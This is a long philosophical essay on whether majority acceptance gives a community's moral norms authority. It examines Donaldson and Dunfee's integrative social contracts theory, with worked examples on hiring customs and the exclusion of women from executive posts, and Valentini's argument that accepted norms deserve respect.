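# Majority Acceptance and the Authority of Local Moral Norms

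## What it means for a norm to rest on community acceptance

A community's moral norms are the standards of behaviour that its members hold one another to. Outsiders often need to know these norms, for example when a company opens a factory abroad, a judge must apply local custom, or a team designs a chatbot for users in many countries. A common answer in business ethics, law and politics is that a norm belongs to a community when most of its members accept it. This answer is attractive because it seems to leave the decision to the people who live with the norm. But someone still has to decide who the members are and what counts as accepting, and a visitor may not know how to behave even with an accurate count.

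### Norms, laws, habits and personal values

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* uses "norms" for the rules by which a group marks out what is appropriate. Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood argue in *Explaining Norms* (2013) that the main function of norms is to make people accountable to one another. Members of a group with a norm against queue-jumping, for example, think they have a right to complain when somebody pushes in.

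Brennan and his co-authors treat laws as formal norms, and Henderson's *Book Review* (2014) of their work distinguishes formal from informal norms by who applies them. Some office or body is responsible for interpreting a formal norm and punishing offenders, whereas a good number of the people who hold an informal norm must do this themselves. A legislature can also repeal a law on a given day, but nobody has a simple way to repeal an informal norm. A statute can therefore stay in force long after people have stopped blaming one another for breaking it.

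A habit can be as widespread as a norm without anyone being obliged to others to follow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of brushing one's teeth in the morning, which nearly everybody does, though not because others expect it.

Personal values differ from norms because one person can hold them alone. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines a norm as a standard of correctness that people share or could share, as opposed to one individual's preference. Some philosophers think this gives too little weight to the individual. Gaus (2014), in a review also titled *Explaining Norms*, describes "personal norms", rules that someone follows even when hardly anyone else expects it, and objects that the definition in Brennan's book excludes them. His example is a person who condemns slavery though everyone else in her society accepts it.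 Whichever definition is right, a count of majority acceptance can detect only shared norms, and it would record the lone opponent of slavery as a dissenter.

### What people do, what they approve of, and what they think others approve of

Behaviour is an unreliable guide to a community's norms, as philosophers have shown with invented cases. In one from *Explaining Norms*, a group of friends meets regularly for lunch at Imelda's Inn. They loathe rules, and none of them would blame a friend who stayed away, so the group has a regular practice but no norm. In another invented case, most Moldovans think it wrong to urinate in public swimming pools and disapprove of anyone who does, yet most of them do it anyway, feel guilty and hide it. Brennan and his co-authors conclude that the Moldovans have a norm that they do not practise.

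Real behaviour can mislead in a similar way. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported in 1972 that starving hunter-gatherers among the Ik of Uganda hunted alone so that they would not have to share their prey, and avoided situations where they might receive a gift. An observer would have seen little sharing, yet a norm of reciprocity explains why people went to such trouble to avoid each other.

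Whether people approve of a norm is different from whether they think others approve of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on social norms calls a person's own view of what people ought to do a "personal normative belief", and their view of what others think people ought to do a "normative expectation". In a study that Dawes published in 1972, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would be. This is a case of pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately reject a norm but wrongly believe that most others support it.

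The distinction matters because people often act on what they believe others think. Warner and DeFleur found in 1969 that whether people discriminated depended mainly on what they believed society expected of them, and less on what they personally thought right. The evidence on private attitudes is mixed, which the encyclopedia entry partly attributes to studies that did not distinguish the two kinds of belief.

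So a definition of "having a norm" has to say which of these facts count. Brennan and his co-authors leave behaviour out. On their account a principle is a norm in a group if and only if:

- a significant proportion of the members have the attitudes that go with the principle, such as believing that people ought to follow it or blaming those who do not; and
- a significant proportion of the members know that a significant proportion have those attitudes.

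The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues that people follow a social norm because they prefer to conform if they expect others to conform and to think conformity right. The business ethicists Thomas Donaldson and Thomas Dunfee call a norm authentic, meaning that the community really has it, only if a large majority both approves of it and follows it.

The three accounts can lead to different conclusions about the same community. The Moldovans have a norm according to Brennan's group, but it is not an authentic norm according to Donaldson and Dunfee, because most people break it. If everyone follows a rule that almost nobody privately likes, Bicchieri can call it a norm so long as people believe that others support it. Brennan's group would probably have to deny that it is a norm, because people cannot know that others approve when the others do not.

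Gaus doubts that odd cases of this sort should decide between theories. He argues that a model that predicts behaviour well is valuable even if it misses a society where everyone is mistaken about everyone else. This is a fair point about explanation, but it helps less when an outsider wants to respect a community's values, because people who follow a rule only because of mistaken beliefs might be glad to lose it.

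### Having a norm and being bound by it

If people follow a norm, approve of it and know that others approve, then by all these measures the community has the norm. Whether the norm binds anyone is a separate moral question, which these measures do not answer. Henderson writes that the principle a group accepts may be "simply awful", and when Brennan and his co-authors say that a group accepts a principle, they do not imply that anyone ought to comply with it. The standard examples are norms that discriminate against women and minorities.

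Most people who hold a moral norm would agree that its popularity is not what makes it right. Brennan's group accordingly defines a moral norm as consisting of judgements that the people making them do not see as based, even partly, on what others do. They contrast this with Oxford dons, who pass the port to the left because that is the done thing. A devout villager who thinks gambling is wrong will not give the agreement of 80% of the village as the reason it is wrong. The 80% is evidence that the village holds the norm, but she has other reasons for obeying it. An outsider who does not share those reasons has only the 80% figure to rely on.

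Acceptance can still matter morally. Gaus defends the view, which he also finds in John Rawls, that some duties of justice are conditional. A person must respect property if enough others recognise and respect it, but the duty lapses where nobody does. On this view, acceptance is one of the conditions for an obligation. Separate arguments would be needed to show that acceptance is enough, and that a norm which binds members also binds a foreign manager who works among them. Donaldson and Dunfee call an authentic norm legitimate, and so able to bind people, only if it also passes a moral test.

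### What a test of acceptance has to settle

Even the factual question of whether a community accepts a norm can't be answered without making several choices, which the usual wording tends to hide. The most obvious is how large the majority must be. "Most people" might mean 51%. "Vast majority" suggests a higher figure without specifying it, and the "significant proportion" in Brennan's definition need not be a majority. A percentage also doesn't distinguish people who would fight for the norm from those who go along with it out of indifference.

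Another question is whether acceptance must be free. The usual signs that it is are exit (a member's ability to leave) and voice (her ability to speak against the norm). Eisenberg and Spinner-Halev (2005), in *Introduction*, contrast the groups that liberals since John Locke have praised, which people join or leave as they please, with ascriptive groups, such as racial and ethnic ones, whose membership is not so open. Staying in the community of one's birth, where one has family and a livelihood, is much weaker evidence of one's view of its rules than staying in a chess club one could leave tomorrow.

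The political theorist Chandran Kukathas nevertheless relies heavily on the right to leave. He holds that the state should protect the individual's freedom to form and leave associations, and otherwise not interfere with cultural groups. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on multiculturalism, he accepts that this means tolerating communities that raise children "unschooled and illiterate" or enforce arranged marriages. It is hard to see how an adult with that upbringing has much ability to leave, or how her compliance could be good evidence of free acceptance.

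The date of the count also matters, because norms can last for generations or collapse abruptly. Smoking in public without asking permission, for example, went from ordinary to unacceptable within living memory. A survey from ten years ago or a colonial official's notebook from a century ago may describe a norm that the community has since dropped.

The hardest choice is who counts as a member of the community. In a town of 1,000 people, 800 might accept a norm that shops stay shut on the weekly day of rest, while 200 reject it. In one district, 160 of the 220 residents reject it, so the norm has majority acceptance in the town but not in the district.

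| Where the boundary runs | Members | Accept | Reject | Share who accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole town | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| The district | 220 | 60 | 160 | 27% |
| The town without the district | 780 | 740 | 40 | 95% |

In this example, whether the norm exists depends on where the community's boundary is drawn, even though everyone's views and the reported figures stay the same. A shopkeeper who wants to open in the district on the day of rest would violate a norm that the town accepts by four to one, but almost three-quarters of her neighbours in the district side with her. If the threshold for acceptance is 75%, the town has the norm and the district does not. At 90%, the town as a whole does not have it either, although the rest of the town, counted separately, does. Lacking the norm does not give the district the opposite one, because the 160 who side with the shopkeeper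 may think only that shops are free to open, not that they ought to. The boundary also determines whether the minority is these 160, as it is in the town, or the 60 who accept the norm, as it is in the district.

Voting on the boundary does not help, because someone would first have to decide who may vote. Democratic theorists know this problem well, and Arrhenius lists some of its names, including Robert Dahl's "the problem of the unit" and Goodin's "the problem of 'constituting the demos'". The demos is the people who rule.

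Culture does not always supply a clear boundary between communities. Critics of multiculturalism such as Jeremy Waldron argue that war, trade, empire and migration have mixed cultures for so long that they are not self-contained wholes. Will Kymlicka, a leading defender of minority rights, grants the mixing but maintains that people still belong to separate "societal cultures", each with social practices based on a shared language. He may well be right about Quebec and the rest of Canada, but his criterion would not separate the district from the town if people in both speak the same language and use the same schools. Drawing a line there requires some other reason, such as where the norm applies or who bears its burdens, and counting the people who accept the norm cannot supply that reason.

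### Who else claims to speak for local values

A majority is also not the only group that could speak for a community, since the people it outvotes are members too. An internal minority consists of members who reject a norm that most other members accept, or who bear its burdens. The phrase goes back at least to Green's *Internal Minorities and their Rights* (1994). Political theorists mostly use it for people, such as religious dissenters, sexual minorities, women and children, inside groups that are themselves minorities in a larger state. In *Justice, Gender, and the Politics of Multiculturalism* (2007), Song points out that "minority" here refers to disadvantage, not numbers. Women, for example, may be half of a community and still have little say in its norms.

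Internal minorities can criticize their own culture without being hostile to it. The women in Song's cases object to particular practices, but they want equality for their group as well as within it. When such a woman gives a different account of what her community values, an outsider cannot dismiss her as someone who has rejected her culture. Song treats cultures as the product of this kind of internal argument and of long contact with other cultures. On that view, a majority figure reflects the state of the argument at the time it was measured.

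Traditional leaders, such as chiefs, elders and clerics, claim authority from their office or their knowledge of custom. Outsiders usually meet them first, and they may well know things about a norm that a survey would miss. They also have an interest in how the community looks. Song warns that a group's representatives may exaggerate its consensus because appearing united strengthens their case for special treatment from the wider society. Kymlicka's distinction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy helps to sort what leaders ask for. He supports "external protections", which are rights a group claims against outsiders, such as protection from the economic power of the larger society. He rejects "internal restrictions", which are rights it claims against its own members. Feminist critics answer that a single measure can do both. For example, respecting a Native community's self-government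 may mean letting its leaders enact membership rules that discriminate against women.

Finally, the state speaks for a whole country and can turn its version of local values into law. An elected government can add that a majority chose it, but people vote for governments on many grounds at once, so an election victory does not measure support for any single norm. States have also helped to make customs that others later take for tradition. Song recounts how the United States, under the Dawes Act of 1887, made Native American men the heads of households, landowners and farmers, which undercut women's role in agriculture. A surveyor who arrived two generations later might have found a large majority in favour of male heads of household, and might have recorded this as an old tribal norm.

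## Donaldson and Dunfee's test for an authentic norm

Companies that work in several countries must work out whether a local practice is really a norm of the place, and decide whether to follow it even if they would act differently at home. Wempe, in *Four Design Criteria for any Future Contractarian Theory of Business Ethics*, cites British American Tobacco, which had a restrictive policy on under-age smoking in its Western markets but did not carry it through in Kenya.

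Donaldson and Dunfee developed integrative social contracts theory for managers in this position. They published it in a 1994 paper and at greater length in a book, *Ties That Bind* (1999). They argued that older ethical theories, such as Kant's ethics and utilitarianism, were too imprecise to settle the problems of a particular company or industry. Their theory starts from the norms of real communities and sets limits on them.

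The theory combines two kinds of social contract. Microsocial contracts are the actual agreements about norms within a company, an industry, a trade association or a national economy. The macrosocial contract is an imaginary agreement among rational people about the ground rules for all these communities. The imaginary people do not know which economic community they belong to or how rich they are, though they do have settled moral convictions. Donaldson and Dunfee argue that they would agree on four terms:

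- each community has a "moral free space" in which to set its own norms;
- a norm set there depends on the consent of the members, who must be free to leave and to object;
- no norm may break a hypernorm, a basic principle that limits the norms of every community; and
- priority rules settle clashes between the norms of different communities.

Wempe doubts that the four terms follow from the imaginary contract. Donaldson and Dunfee describe the people making it, and their motives, so loosely that those people might just as well agree on other reasonable terms. The four may still be good rules, but they would then need a different defence.

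### The three conditions

The 1994 paper contains an exact definition, which Scharding and Warren (2022), in *When Workplace Norms Conflict*, quote in full. It concerns a norm, a situation that keeps recurring, and a community. The norm is authentic if and only if:

1. most members approve of complying with the norm in that situation;
2. most members disapprove of deviating from it; and
3. a substantial percentage of members ("well over 50%") comply with it when they meet the situation.

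Unlike the first condition, the second separates duties from acts that are admirable but optional. If most people in a town approve of giving blood but don't disapprove of anyone who doesn't, the town has no norm that people must give blood. The third condition excludes rules that people believe in but ignore, such as the Moldovans' rule about swimming pools.

The 1994 wording is stricter about conduct than about attitudes, because a bare majority is enough for approval ("most") but not for compliance ("well over 50%"). The 1999 book requires a "substantial majority" for both, so a norm that 55% approve of and 75% follow would pass the earlier test but probably fail the later one. Burg, in *Deliberative Business Ethics*, calls the requirement a "supermajority", which in voting rules often means two-thirds, but none of these terms sets an exact threshold.

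### A hiring custom put to the test

Donaldson described a custom that suits the test well in "Values in Tension", a 1996 *Harvard Business Review* article. As Washington State University's *Navigating Ethics Across National Borders* recounts it, some Indian companies promise to hire an employee's child once the child reaches a certain level of schooling, and they keep the promise even when other applicants are better qualified. Employees prize this benefit because jobs are scarce and family ties matter a great deal, but managers newly arrived from the United States often regard it as nepotism.

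Suppose a community with this custom has 200 members. Of these, 150 approve of keeping the promise, 140 disapprove of breaking it, and 130 keep it.

| Condition | Members | Share | Over half | Two-thirds | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve of compliance | 150 | 75% | Met | Met | Not met |
| Disapprove of deviance | 140 | 70% | Met | Met | Not met |
| Comply | 130 | 65% | Met | Not met | Not met |

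The custom passes the 1994 test if 65% counts as "well over 50%", as it seems to. It fails a two-thirds threshold because four more people would have to comply. If a company's policy was to respect only norms supported by a "vast majority", and its lawyers took that to mean 80%, the custom would fail on all three counts.

The test also counts each condition separately, so the three groups need not be the same people. With these figures, as few as 90 members, less than half of the community, might hold both attitudes, and as few as 20 might hold both and also comply. In another community with the same figures, all 130 who comply might hold both attitudes. The definition treats the two communities alike, although the first is much more divided.

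Another difficulty is that the third condition covers only members who face the situation, and most people never decide whom to hire. The figure of 130 in 200 assumes that all 200 have made such a decision. If only 20 have filled a vacancy, the relevant figure might be 13 out of 20, which is also 65%. If two of those 13 stopped complying, compliance would fall to 55%, which is hardly "well over" half. The status of a custom that the whole community cares about can therefore depend on how a few managers act.

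The count may leave out the people who lose by the custom. If the 200 are the firm's employees, the better-qualified applicants it turned away are not part of the community. If there are 100 such applicants and 10 of them approve of the custom, including them would cut approval from 75% to 53%.

### Consent through exit and voice

Donaldson and Dunfee hold that the moral force of a local norm comes from the members' consent. Hardly anyone signs an agreement to follow a community's norms, so consent has to be inferred from people staying and complying. To support that inference, the theory requires a right of exit and a right of voice. Neither right is among the three conditions, but Wempe and Burg both describe them as preconditions for an authentic norm. On their reading, even a perfect survey of attitudes and conduct would not be enough to show that a norm is authentic.

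It is less clear how easy leaving has to be. Wempe describes exit in business as voluntary but burdened by opportunity costs, meaning whatever a person gives up by going. In the hiring example, that may be a lot. An employee whose daughter is two years from finishing school would lose the job promised to her daughter if she resigned, so the custom gives people a reason to stay. Her staying shows that she values the benefit, but it is poor evidence that she thinks the custom is right, and even weaker evidence that she would have agreed to it before she had a child.

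Burg also doubts, more generally, that a norm's acceptance creates a duty to follow it. He points out that most norms work well for somebody, so a norm's survival is not much of a reason to follow it. Donaldson and Dunfee's reply would have to rest on consent, which is an awkward basis for the duties of a foreign manager, who has agreed to work in the community but may have had no part in making its norms. The philosopher Laura Valentini has offered a different argument that accepted norms deserve respect.

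### Hypernorms and the evidence for them

The moral test for a legitimate norm is that it breaks no hypernorm. Burg gives the example of a community of contract killers who all support their trade. Their norm could pass any test of acceptance, but Donaldson and Dunfee would still say that a manager must not kill for profit.

Hypernorms come in three kinds. Procedural hypernorms are the rights of exit and voice. Structural hypernorms cover what an economic community needs to organise itself, whatever its members prefer. Substantive hypernorms limit the content of local norms, for example by ruling out bribery, and matter most when a manager has a practical question.

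A manager has to look for the substantive hypernorms, starting from the decision at hand, because the imaginary contract does not produce them. Donaldson and Dunfee list eleven possible sources of evidence for a hypernorm and three sources of evidence against it. If the evidence favours the hypernorm on balance, the manager may presume that it exists until someone shows otherwise.

Donaldson and Dunfee work through four cases in their book. In one, a manager at an aircraft manufacturer is considering a payment of $5 million to the defence minister of a developing country. Such payments violate guidelines from Transparency International and the OECD, business codes and many countries' laws, and major religions and philosophies condemn them. But the payments are widespread, and many people accept them as a way to win business. Donaldson and Dunfee conclude that this is not enough to overturn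 the presumption against bribery.

In another case, a global chemical company required helmets wherever overhead cranes were operating. Its workers in Korea protested, and the local manager dropped the requirement. Local norms did not call for helmets, and the workers preferred comfort to safety. Yet Donaldson and Dunfee presume a hypernorm that requires feasible protection against serious injury, based on the standards of the International Labour Organization (ILO) and on religious and philosophical teachings. So a hypernorm can override a majority's preference in order to protect that majority, even if no minority has complained.

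Evidence of this kind does not always establish a hypernorm. In a third case, a market research firm tells the people it interviews that its consumer survey is independent, although it is collecting information for clients. Many religions, philosophies and laws support telling the truth, but Donaldson and Dunfee find none of their rules specific enough to settle whether the firm must volunteer more information.

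Wempe objects that the cases contain no rule for weighing the evidence. He quotes Hartman and colleagues, who ask how many "hits" a principle needs before it becomes a hypernorm. It is also not obvious that an ILO standard and the teaching of a major religion should have equal weight. Wempe suspects that the procedure is really an appeal to common sense. This objection is less damaging in the bribery case, where nearly all the evidence points the same way, than in disputes where religions and legal systems disagree.

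### Women in executive posts

The treatment of women at work is one such dispute. Mayer and Cava (1995), in *Social Contract Theory and Gender Discrimination*, asked how the theory could guide a manager in a country indifferent or hostile to equality between the sexes. They found nothing in Donaldson and Dunfee's writings up to then that would make even the most blatant sex discrimination unethical where local norms tolerated it. If most people in the host country approved of keeping women out of senior jobs, and firms did so, the theory contained no hypernorm against it.

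The 1999 book gave a partial answer. Its fourth case concerns a delivery company that must decide whether to assign women to drive a van in Saudi Arabia, where custom then barred women from driving. Donaldson and Dunfee presumed a hypernorm against this discrimination, citing the United Nations, the ILO, the laws of many countries, and major religions and philosophies. They considered the Saudi norm's religious basis as contrary evidence, but noted that the vast majority of other Muslim countries did not share that interpretation.

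Scharding and Warren still regard the matter as unsettled for executive posts. They argue that people around the world agree that women have dignity but disagree about what respect for it requires. Members of some societies think such respect is compatible with an all-male board, while members of others think it demands equal opportunity, and a hypernorm of respect for dignity is too general to settle the disagreement. Donaldson and Dunfee could answer that the evidence they used against the driving ban also counts against excluding women from management. That seems right, but the result then depends on which bodies a manager consults and how much weight she gives them.

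Freeman and Harris, in *Creating Ties That Bind*, turn this difficulty into a dilemma. If hypernorms are firm principles that defeat any local norm, the theory brings back the abstract ethics that Donaldson and Dunfee wanted to escape. If they are minimal guidelines that nearly everyone can accept, such as not harming innocent people, they are too vague to guide anyone. Several critics therefore asked for a list of hypernorms. Donaldson and Dunfee declined because they thought a manager would get better results by defining the decision first and then looking for the principles relevant to it.

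Freeman and Harris would rather connect principles and practices through conversation. Their example is child labour, which many people condemn as a violation of a universal right but some communities regard as a necessity. They suggest distinguishing work on a family farm from exploitation in a sweatshop, and asking whether a job leaves time for schooling. People could then develop principles more specific than a hypernorm, and revise either the principles or the practices as they learned more. This would help a manager with the details, but it also gives a community that profits from child labour more opportunity to defend it.

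Andreas Scherer and Guido Palazzo questioned whether hypernorms were defensible. They drew on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that a norm's validity depends on whether those affected could agree to it in free discussion. *The Enduring Potential of Justified Hypernorms* (Scholz, de los Reyes and Smith, 2019) responds with a revised theory called ISCT*. Under this theory, a company would subscribe to a set of hypernorms justified through suitable discussion. It would treat them as fixed limits and work out local norms within them by talking to the people its business affects.

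This answers Wempe's complaint about weighing evidence better than a longer list of sources would, because the justification no longer depends on counting religions and treaties. It depends entirely on the discussion. A company that is allowed to choose its own portfolio of principles has an obvious incentive to pick undemanding ones, and women in a firm that bars them from senior posts probably had little say in the discussions that settled its norms.

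### When most staff disapprove of what the firm does

So far the attitudes and the conduct have matched. Scharding and Warren compare three workplaces to show what happens when the two differ.

| Workplace | Does the firm exclude women from executive posts? | What most staff think of exclusion | Authentic norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | No | Disapprove | Women ought not to be excluded |
| Second | Yes | Approve | Women ought to be excluded |
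| Third | Yes | Disapprove | None |

In the third workplace, the exclusion of women fails Donaldson and Dunfee's test because most members disapprove of it. The opposite norm, that the firm should consider women, fails because nobody acts on it. There is therefore no authentic norm either way. According to Scharding and Warren, Donaldson and Dunfee's theory neither endorses nor prohibits the practice, and it does not refer the manager to another ethical theory that would decide.

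Such a practice might last because the staff misjudge one another's views, as many Saudi men did when they underestimated other men's support for women working. It might also last because the people who dislike it have no power over promotions. Scharding and Warren cite research on "psychological contracts", which are employees' beliefs about what they and their employer owe each other. Studies by Robinson and Rousseau and by Morrison and Robinson describe a firm that cut commissions retroactively and one that failed to contribute to a retirement fund as expected. Robinson and Rousseau called violations of this sort typical. The research shows that many individual employees disapprove of what their firm does, but not how often most of the staff disapprove of an established practice, as in the third workplace.

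Donaldson and Dunfee have a partial reply. If no authentic norm supports excluding women, a manager cannot defend the practice as local custom, and she breaks no local norm by promoting a woman. If the hypernorm presumed in the driving case extends to executives, she ought to promote qualified women anyway. But without that hypernorm, the theory leaves her free to keep excluding them, even when staff object.

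### A veto for reasons that others can share

Scharding and Warren's alternative applies whether or not a practice has majority support. They borrow from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who judges principles by whether anyone could reasonably reject them. On their account, a workplace practice is unethical if even one affected person has an "intersubjectively valid" reason to veto it. Roughly, such a reason appeals to an ethical standard, and others can understand and share it. The standards include well-being, fairness, people's equal status, and their claims (what they are entitled to under existing arrangements). The objector must also want to cooperate with the others.

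A manager who decides not to promote Jean because she is a woman would first state the principle behind the decision, that the firm keeps women out of executive posts. The manager would then identify everyone the principle affects, paying particular attention to people with little power and people in a minority. Next, the manager would imagine how each of them might object and ask whether any objection rests on one of the standards. If one does, the practice is unethical no matter how many employees like it.

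Jean's complaint that the rule harms her own career is not enough, but her complaint that it fails to respect women's dignity is sufficient. A colleague who dislikes Jean and is privately glad she lost the promotion could object for the same reason. The manager can recognise that reason even if nobody has spoken up, because what matters is whether it exists.

Scharding and Warren apply the distinction to two other complaints. In one, a firm builds a single bathroom and marks it "men only", so its only female employee has to use one in another building. Her male colleagues can easily imagine the discomfort from their own point of view, so her veto is valid even in a society that reserves executive posts for men. In the other, a firm's best salesperson wants much more paid holiday than everyone else. Whether her objection to equal holidays is valid depends on the workplace, for example on whether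 staff have traditionally been entitled to rewards for performance.

A critic might find it absurd that one employee out of 100,000 can condemn a practice. Scharding and Warren answer that the other 99,999 can understand and share a valid objection, so the manager is not just preferring one person's wishes to everyone else's. The bathroom case supports their answer. But in more controversial cases, people may understand an objection and still reject it, and Scharding and Warren then need to explain why those people ought to share it.

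The second workplace is the harder test, and Scharding and Warren's remarks about it are in tension. They want managers to apply each standard as people in that workplace understand it, and they describe a workplace where nobody, including the women, feels that excluding women disparages them. A woman who came to disagree would have to show that the exclusion offends dignity as her colleagues understand it, so the majority's view would decide the question after all. But elsewhere they write that the judgement of one employee with Kantian convictions is enough to make the practice unethical. That protects the dissenter much better, but it leaves the local understanding of dignity little influence on the outcome.

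The procedure also relies on the manager to imagine other people's objections, and she might dismiss the inconvenient ones as selfish. Scharding and Warren concede this danger, but they think that requiring a reference to a recognised standard makes such abuse harder than it would be under a bare test of reasonableness. They also admit that managers would struggle to reflect on the views of people they do not know, such as new business partners abroad, so they still see a role for Donaldson and Dunfee's theory in international business. A newcomer can perhaps use the veto test as a reminder to look for objectors, but she should not trust her own guesses about what they would say.

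### Finding out what people accept, and keeping up with them

Counting norms abroad is also difficult. Wempe reports that Bryan Husted raised problems with the theory's empirical methods in 1999, illustrating them with discriminatory practices in Mexico. *An examination of integrative social contracts theory* (2000), which concerns drug testing by companies, concludes that the theory is not well suited to empirical testing, although researchers can test expectations derived from it.

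Burg gives reasons for the difficulty. Researchers have found it harder to get information about attitudes than about behaviour, and outsiders may miss norms that members take for granted. Companies' codes of conduct are easy to obtain, but he calls them only "weak shadows" of the norms that people in business really hold. According to Burg, Dunfee himself complained that researchers who applied the theory, including in a paper he had co-written, had ignored authentic norms, made too little use of them or aggregated them inappropriately.

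Managers also need to know how seriously people take a norm, and even an accurate survey would not tell them, because the test records each norm only as present or absent. Americans have norms against murder, embezzlement, public nudity and talking with one's mouth full, to use Burg's examples, but they do not regard these as equally serious. Minority views also count for little in the test, although a small group can do great damage to a company's reputation and its objections may be the first sign that a norm is changing.

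Phillips and Johnson-Cramer suggest that the theory needs a more dynamic conception of norms, and Burg takes up their suggestion. In the early stages of a new norm, people may come to believe in it before they act on it, so the test will not detect it until their conduct changes too. Change also matters for the hiring custom, because a company may make its promise when an employee's child is born and have to keep it some eighteen years later. If 75% of the community approve at the start and approval falls by two percentage points a year, only 39% will approve when the child applies for the job. The new generation may then resent a custom their parents consented to, while the employee has relied on the promise for most of her career. A new survey would show the change in opinion, but the company still would not know whether it owed the child a job.

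Burg's remedy is deliberation. He argues that outside observation cannot conclusively establish a community's norms, and that managers have to talk with the people affected, who may work out what they think as they talk. This would reveal emerging norms sooner than a survey of conduct, but it also gives the manager some influence over the norms she is trying to discover. Song's warning about representatives who exaggerate their group's consensus also applies, since a manager is likely to talk to whoever is easiest to find.

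### Six rules for clashes between communities

Two communities can each have a norm that passes every test and still disagree about what a company should do. For these cases Donaldson and Dunfee offer six priority rules, which they treat as rules of thumb:

1. If a transaction stays within one community and has no significant adverse effects on other people or communities, that community's norms apply.
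2. If a community has its own norms for resolving such conflicts, those apply, with the same proviso about adverse effects.
3. The more extensive or global the community behind a norm, the more priority the norm should have.
4. Norms that are essential to the economic environment of the transaction take priority over norms that might damage it.
5. If several norms conflict, a pattern of agreement among them is a reason to favour the norms that agree.
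6. Precise norms ordinarily take priority over vaguer ones.

The rules can favour different sides in the same case. Suppose an American company in India has a precise worldwide policy of hiring the best-qualified applicant. The first rule seems to support the local custom, unless missing out on a job counts as a significant adverse effect on the rejected applicants. The third might support the company's policy because it covers more countries, or the Indian custom if many more people accept it. The sixth favours neither, since the Indian custom of promising to hire an employee's child is also precise.

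Douglas (2000), in *Integrative Social Contracts Theory*, argues that well-conceived priority rules could do everything hypernorms do, and more simply. The proviso about adverse effects partly supports this, because it already limits what a community may do to outsiders, but it does not obviously protect the community's own members. Prohibiting a firm from excluding its female staff from promotion would require a further rule, which would look very much like a hypernorm.

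The third rule faces the most serious political objection. Burg illustrates it with a chemist who is a US citizen, a member of a professional group and a company employee. National norms outrank those of her profession, which outrank those of her employer. Burg thinks this works well enough when larger communities have fewer and more general norms that most people can accept. But Kurds in Iraq and Turkey, Basques in northern Spain and Muslims in Israel may put their own cultural community's norms above the state's, and may expect companies to do the same. Under the rule, their norms would give way because they are the smaller group, even though their position as a minority is often what is in dispute.

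### When a government disagrees with the majority

A law is not an authentic norm just because a government has passed it. Suppose a state bans preferential hiring of employees' children, but 150 of the 200 people in the earlier example still approve of the custom. If all 130 who followed it continue in secret, it remains authentic. If half of them stop for fear of a fine, compliance falls to about a third and the custom is no longer an authentic norm, although nobody has changed their mind about it.

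If most citizens approve of the ban and obey it, the country has an authentic norm against the custom, and the third priority rule favours the country over the smaller community. If most citizens reject the ban, the country has no such norm to set against the local one. A company might still have a duty to obey the ban, perhaps because most citizens accept a general norm of obeying even laws they dislike, or because a structural hypernorm protects a legal system on which the economy depends. But that duty would not depend on local support for the ban.

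The opposite case is a government that requires a practice most people reject. It might order firms to keep women out of executive posts, and every firm might comply. This resembles the third workplace, but on a national scale. Under Donaldson and Dunfee's test, the exclusion of women would still not be an authentic norm, and an official who called it part of the nation's values would be mistaken. A government can destroy an authentic norm by force, but it cannot create one unless most people come to approve of the practice. It can change people's attitudes over time, so a norm that began as an order may later pass the test.

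The right of voice matters most in this situation. If people risk their jobs or their freedom by criticising the government's rule, a company cannot tell from a survey showing 90% approval who agrees with the rule and who is afraid to say no. A company there may be unable to establish whether the norm is authentic, however much it spends on research.

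## Valentini's argument that accepted norms deserve respect

Donaldson and Dunfee's appeal to consent does not explain why a visitor who has never agreed to a community's norms should respect them, yet most people would expect her to. Valentini gives an explanation that covers visitors in her article *Respect for Persons and the Moral Force of Socially Constructed Norms* (2019), and develops it in her book *Morality and Socially Constructed Norms* (2023). She argues that people have a duty to respect one another's commitments, and that a community's norms exist because people there are committed to them.

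### Does acceptance matter in itself?

People often have good reasons to do what a norm requires that don't depend on its being a norm. Drivers should stop at red lights, for example, because driving on is dangerous. On what Valentini calls the deflationary view, reasons like these are the only reasons to comply, and other people's acceptance of a norm doesn't add another. She challenges this view by looking for cases where the ordinary reasons are missing but breaking the norm still seems wrong.

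In one of Valentini's examples, her father-in-law stopped at a red light in a German village late at night, although he could see the road was empty. In another, a family at a campsite uses a neighbour's barbecue while he is out for the day, and puts everything back so carefully that he never notices. The third concerns President George W. Bush, who authorised surveillance inside the United States without court warrants after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Valentini asks readers to suppose that this broke the law but happened only once and was indispensable for averting serious terrorist threats. She thinks he would still owe citizens an explanation.

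Valentini admits that the traffic light example is weak evidence, since most southern Italians would see nothing wrong with driving on. The barbecue example is more convincing. A deflationist could say the family took a risk with someone else's property, but she points out that a norm that let people borrow things when it did no harm would be just as morally acceptable. If the family did wrong, it must be because of the norm that campers actually have. A determined deflationist can still deny that they did anything wrong.

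### From commitments to a duty

On Valentini's definition, a norm exists when enough people in a place accept a requirement as binding. To accept it, they must robustly intend it to serve as a standard for their own and others' behaviour, an intention Valentini calls a commitment. Someone who drops this intention whenever she is last in line does not accept the norm of queuing. Like Brennan and his co-authors, Valentini thinks a norm can exist without compliance. In her example, villagers who forget to queue on the morning after a violent attack still have the norm.

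In *Do Socially Constructed Norms have Moral Force?*, a summary of her book, Valentini (2024) adds that people must believe they ought to do what the norm requires. If everyone queues only because of pluralistic ignorance, there is no norm in her sense, and so nothing to respect.

Her argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Everyone has a duty to respect other people's commitments, provided that these are genuine and morally permissible.
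2. Norms exist because their supporters are committed to them, so anyone who breaks a norm fails to respect those commitments.
3. Everyone therefore has a duty to follow the norms of the place they are in, provided that the supporters' commitments are genuine and morally permissible.

The duty is "pro tanto", meaning that other considerations can outweigh it. Most of the argument depends on the first premise. Valentini supports it by arguing that respecting someone means respecting the particular person she has made of herself, as well as her general capacity to choose. That might mean moving a meeting by an hour so that a colleague can go to church, or not asking a friend who is committed to honesty to tell a lie.

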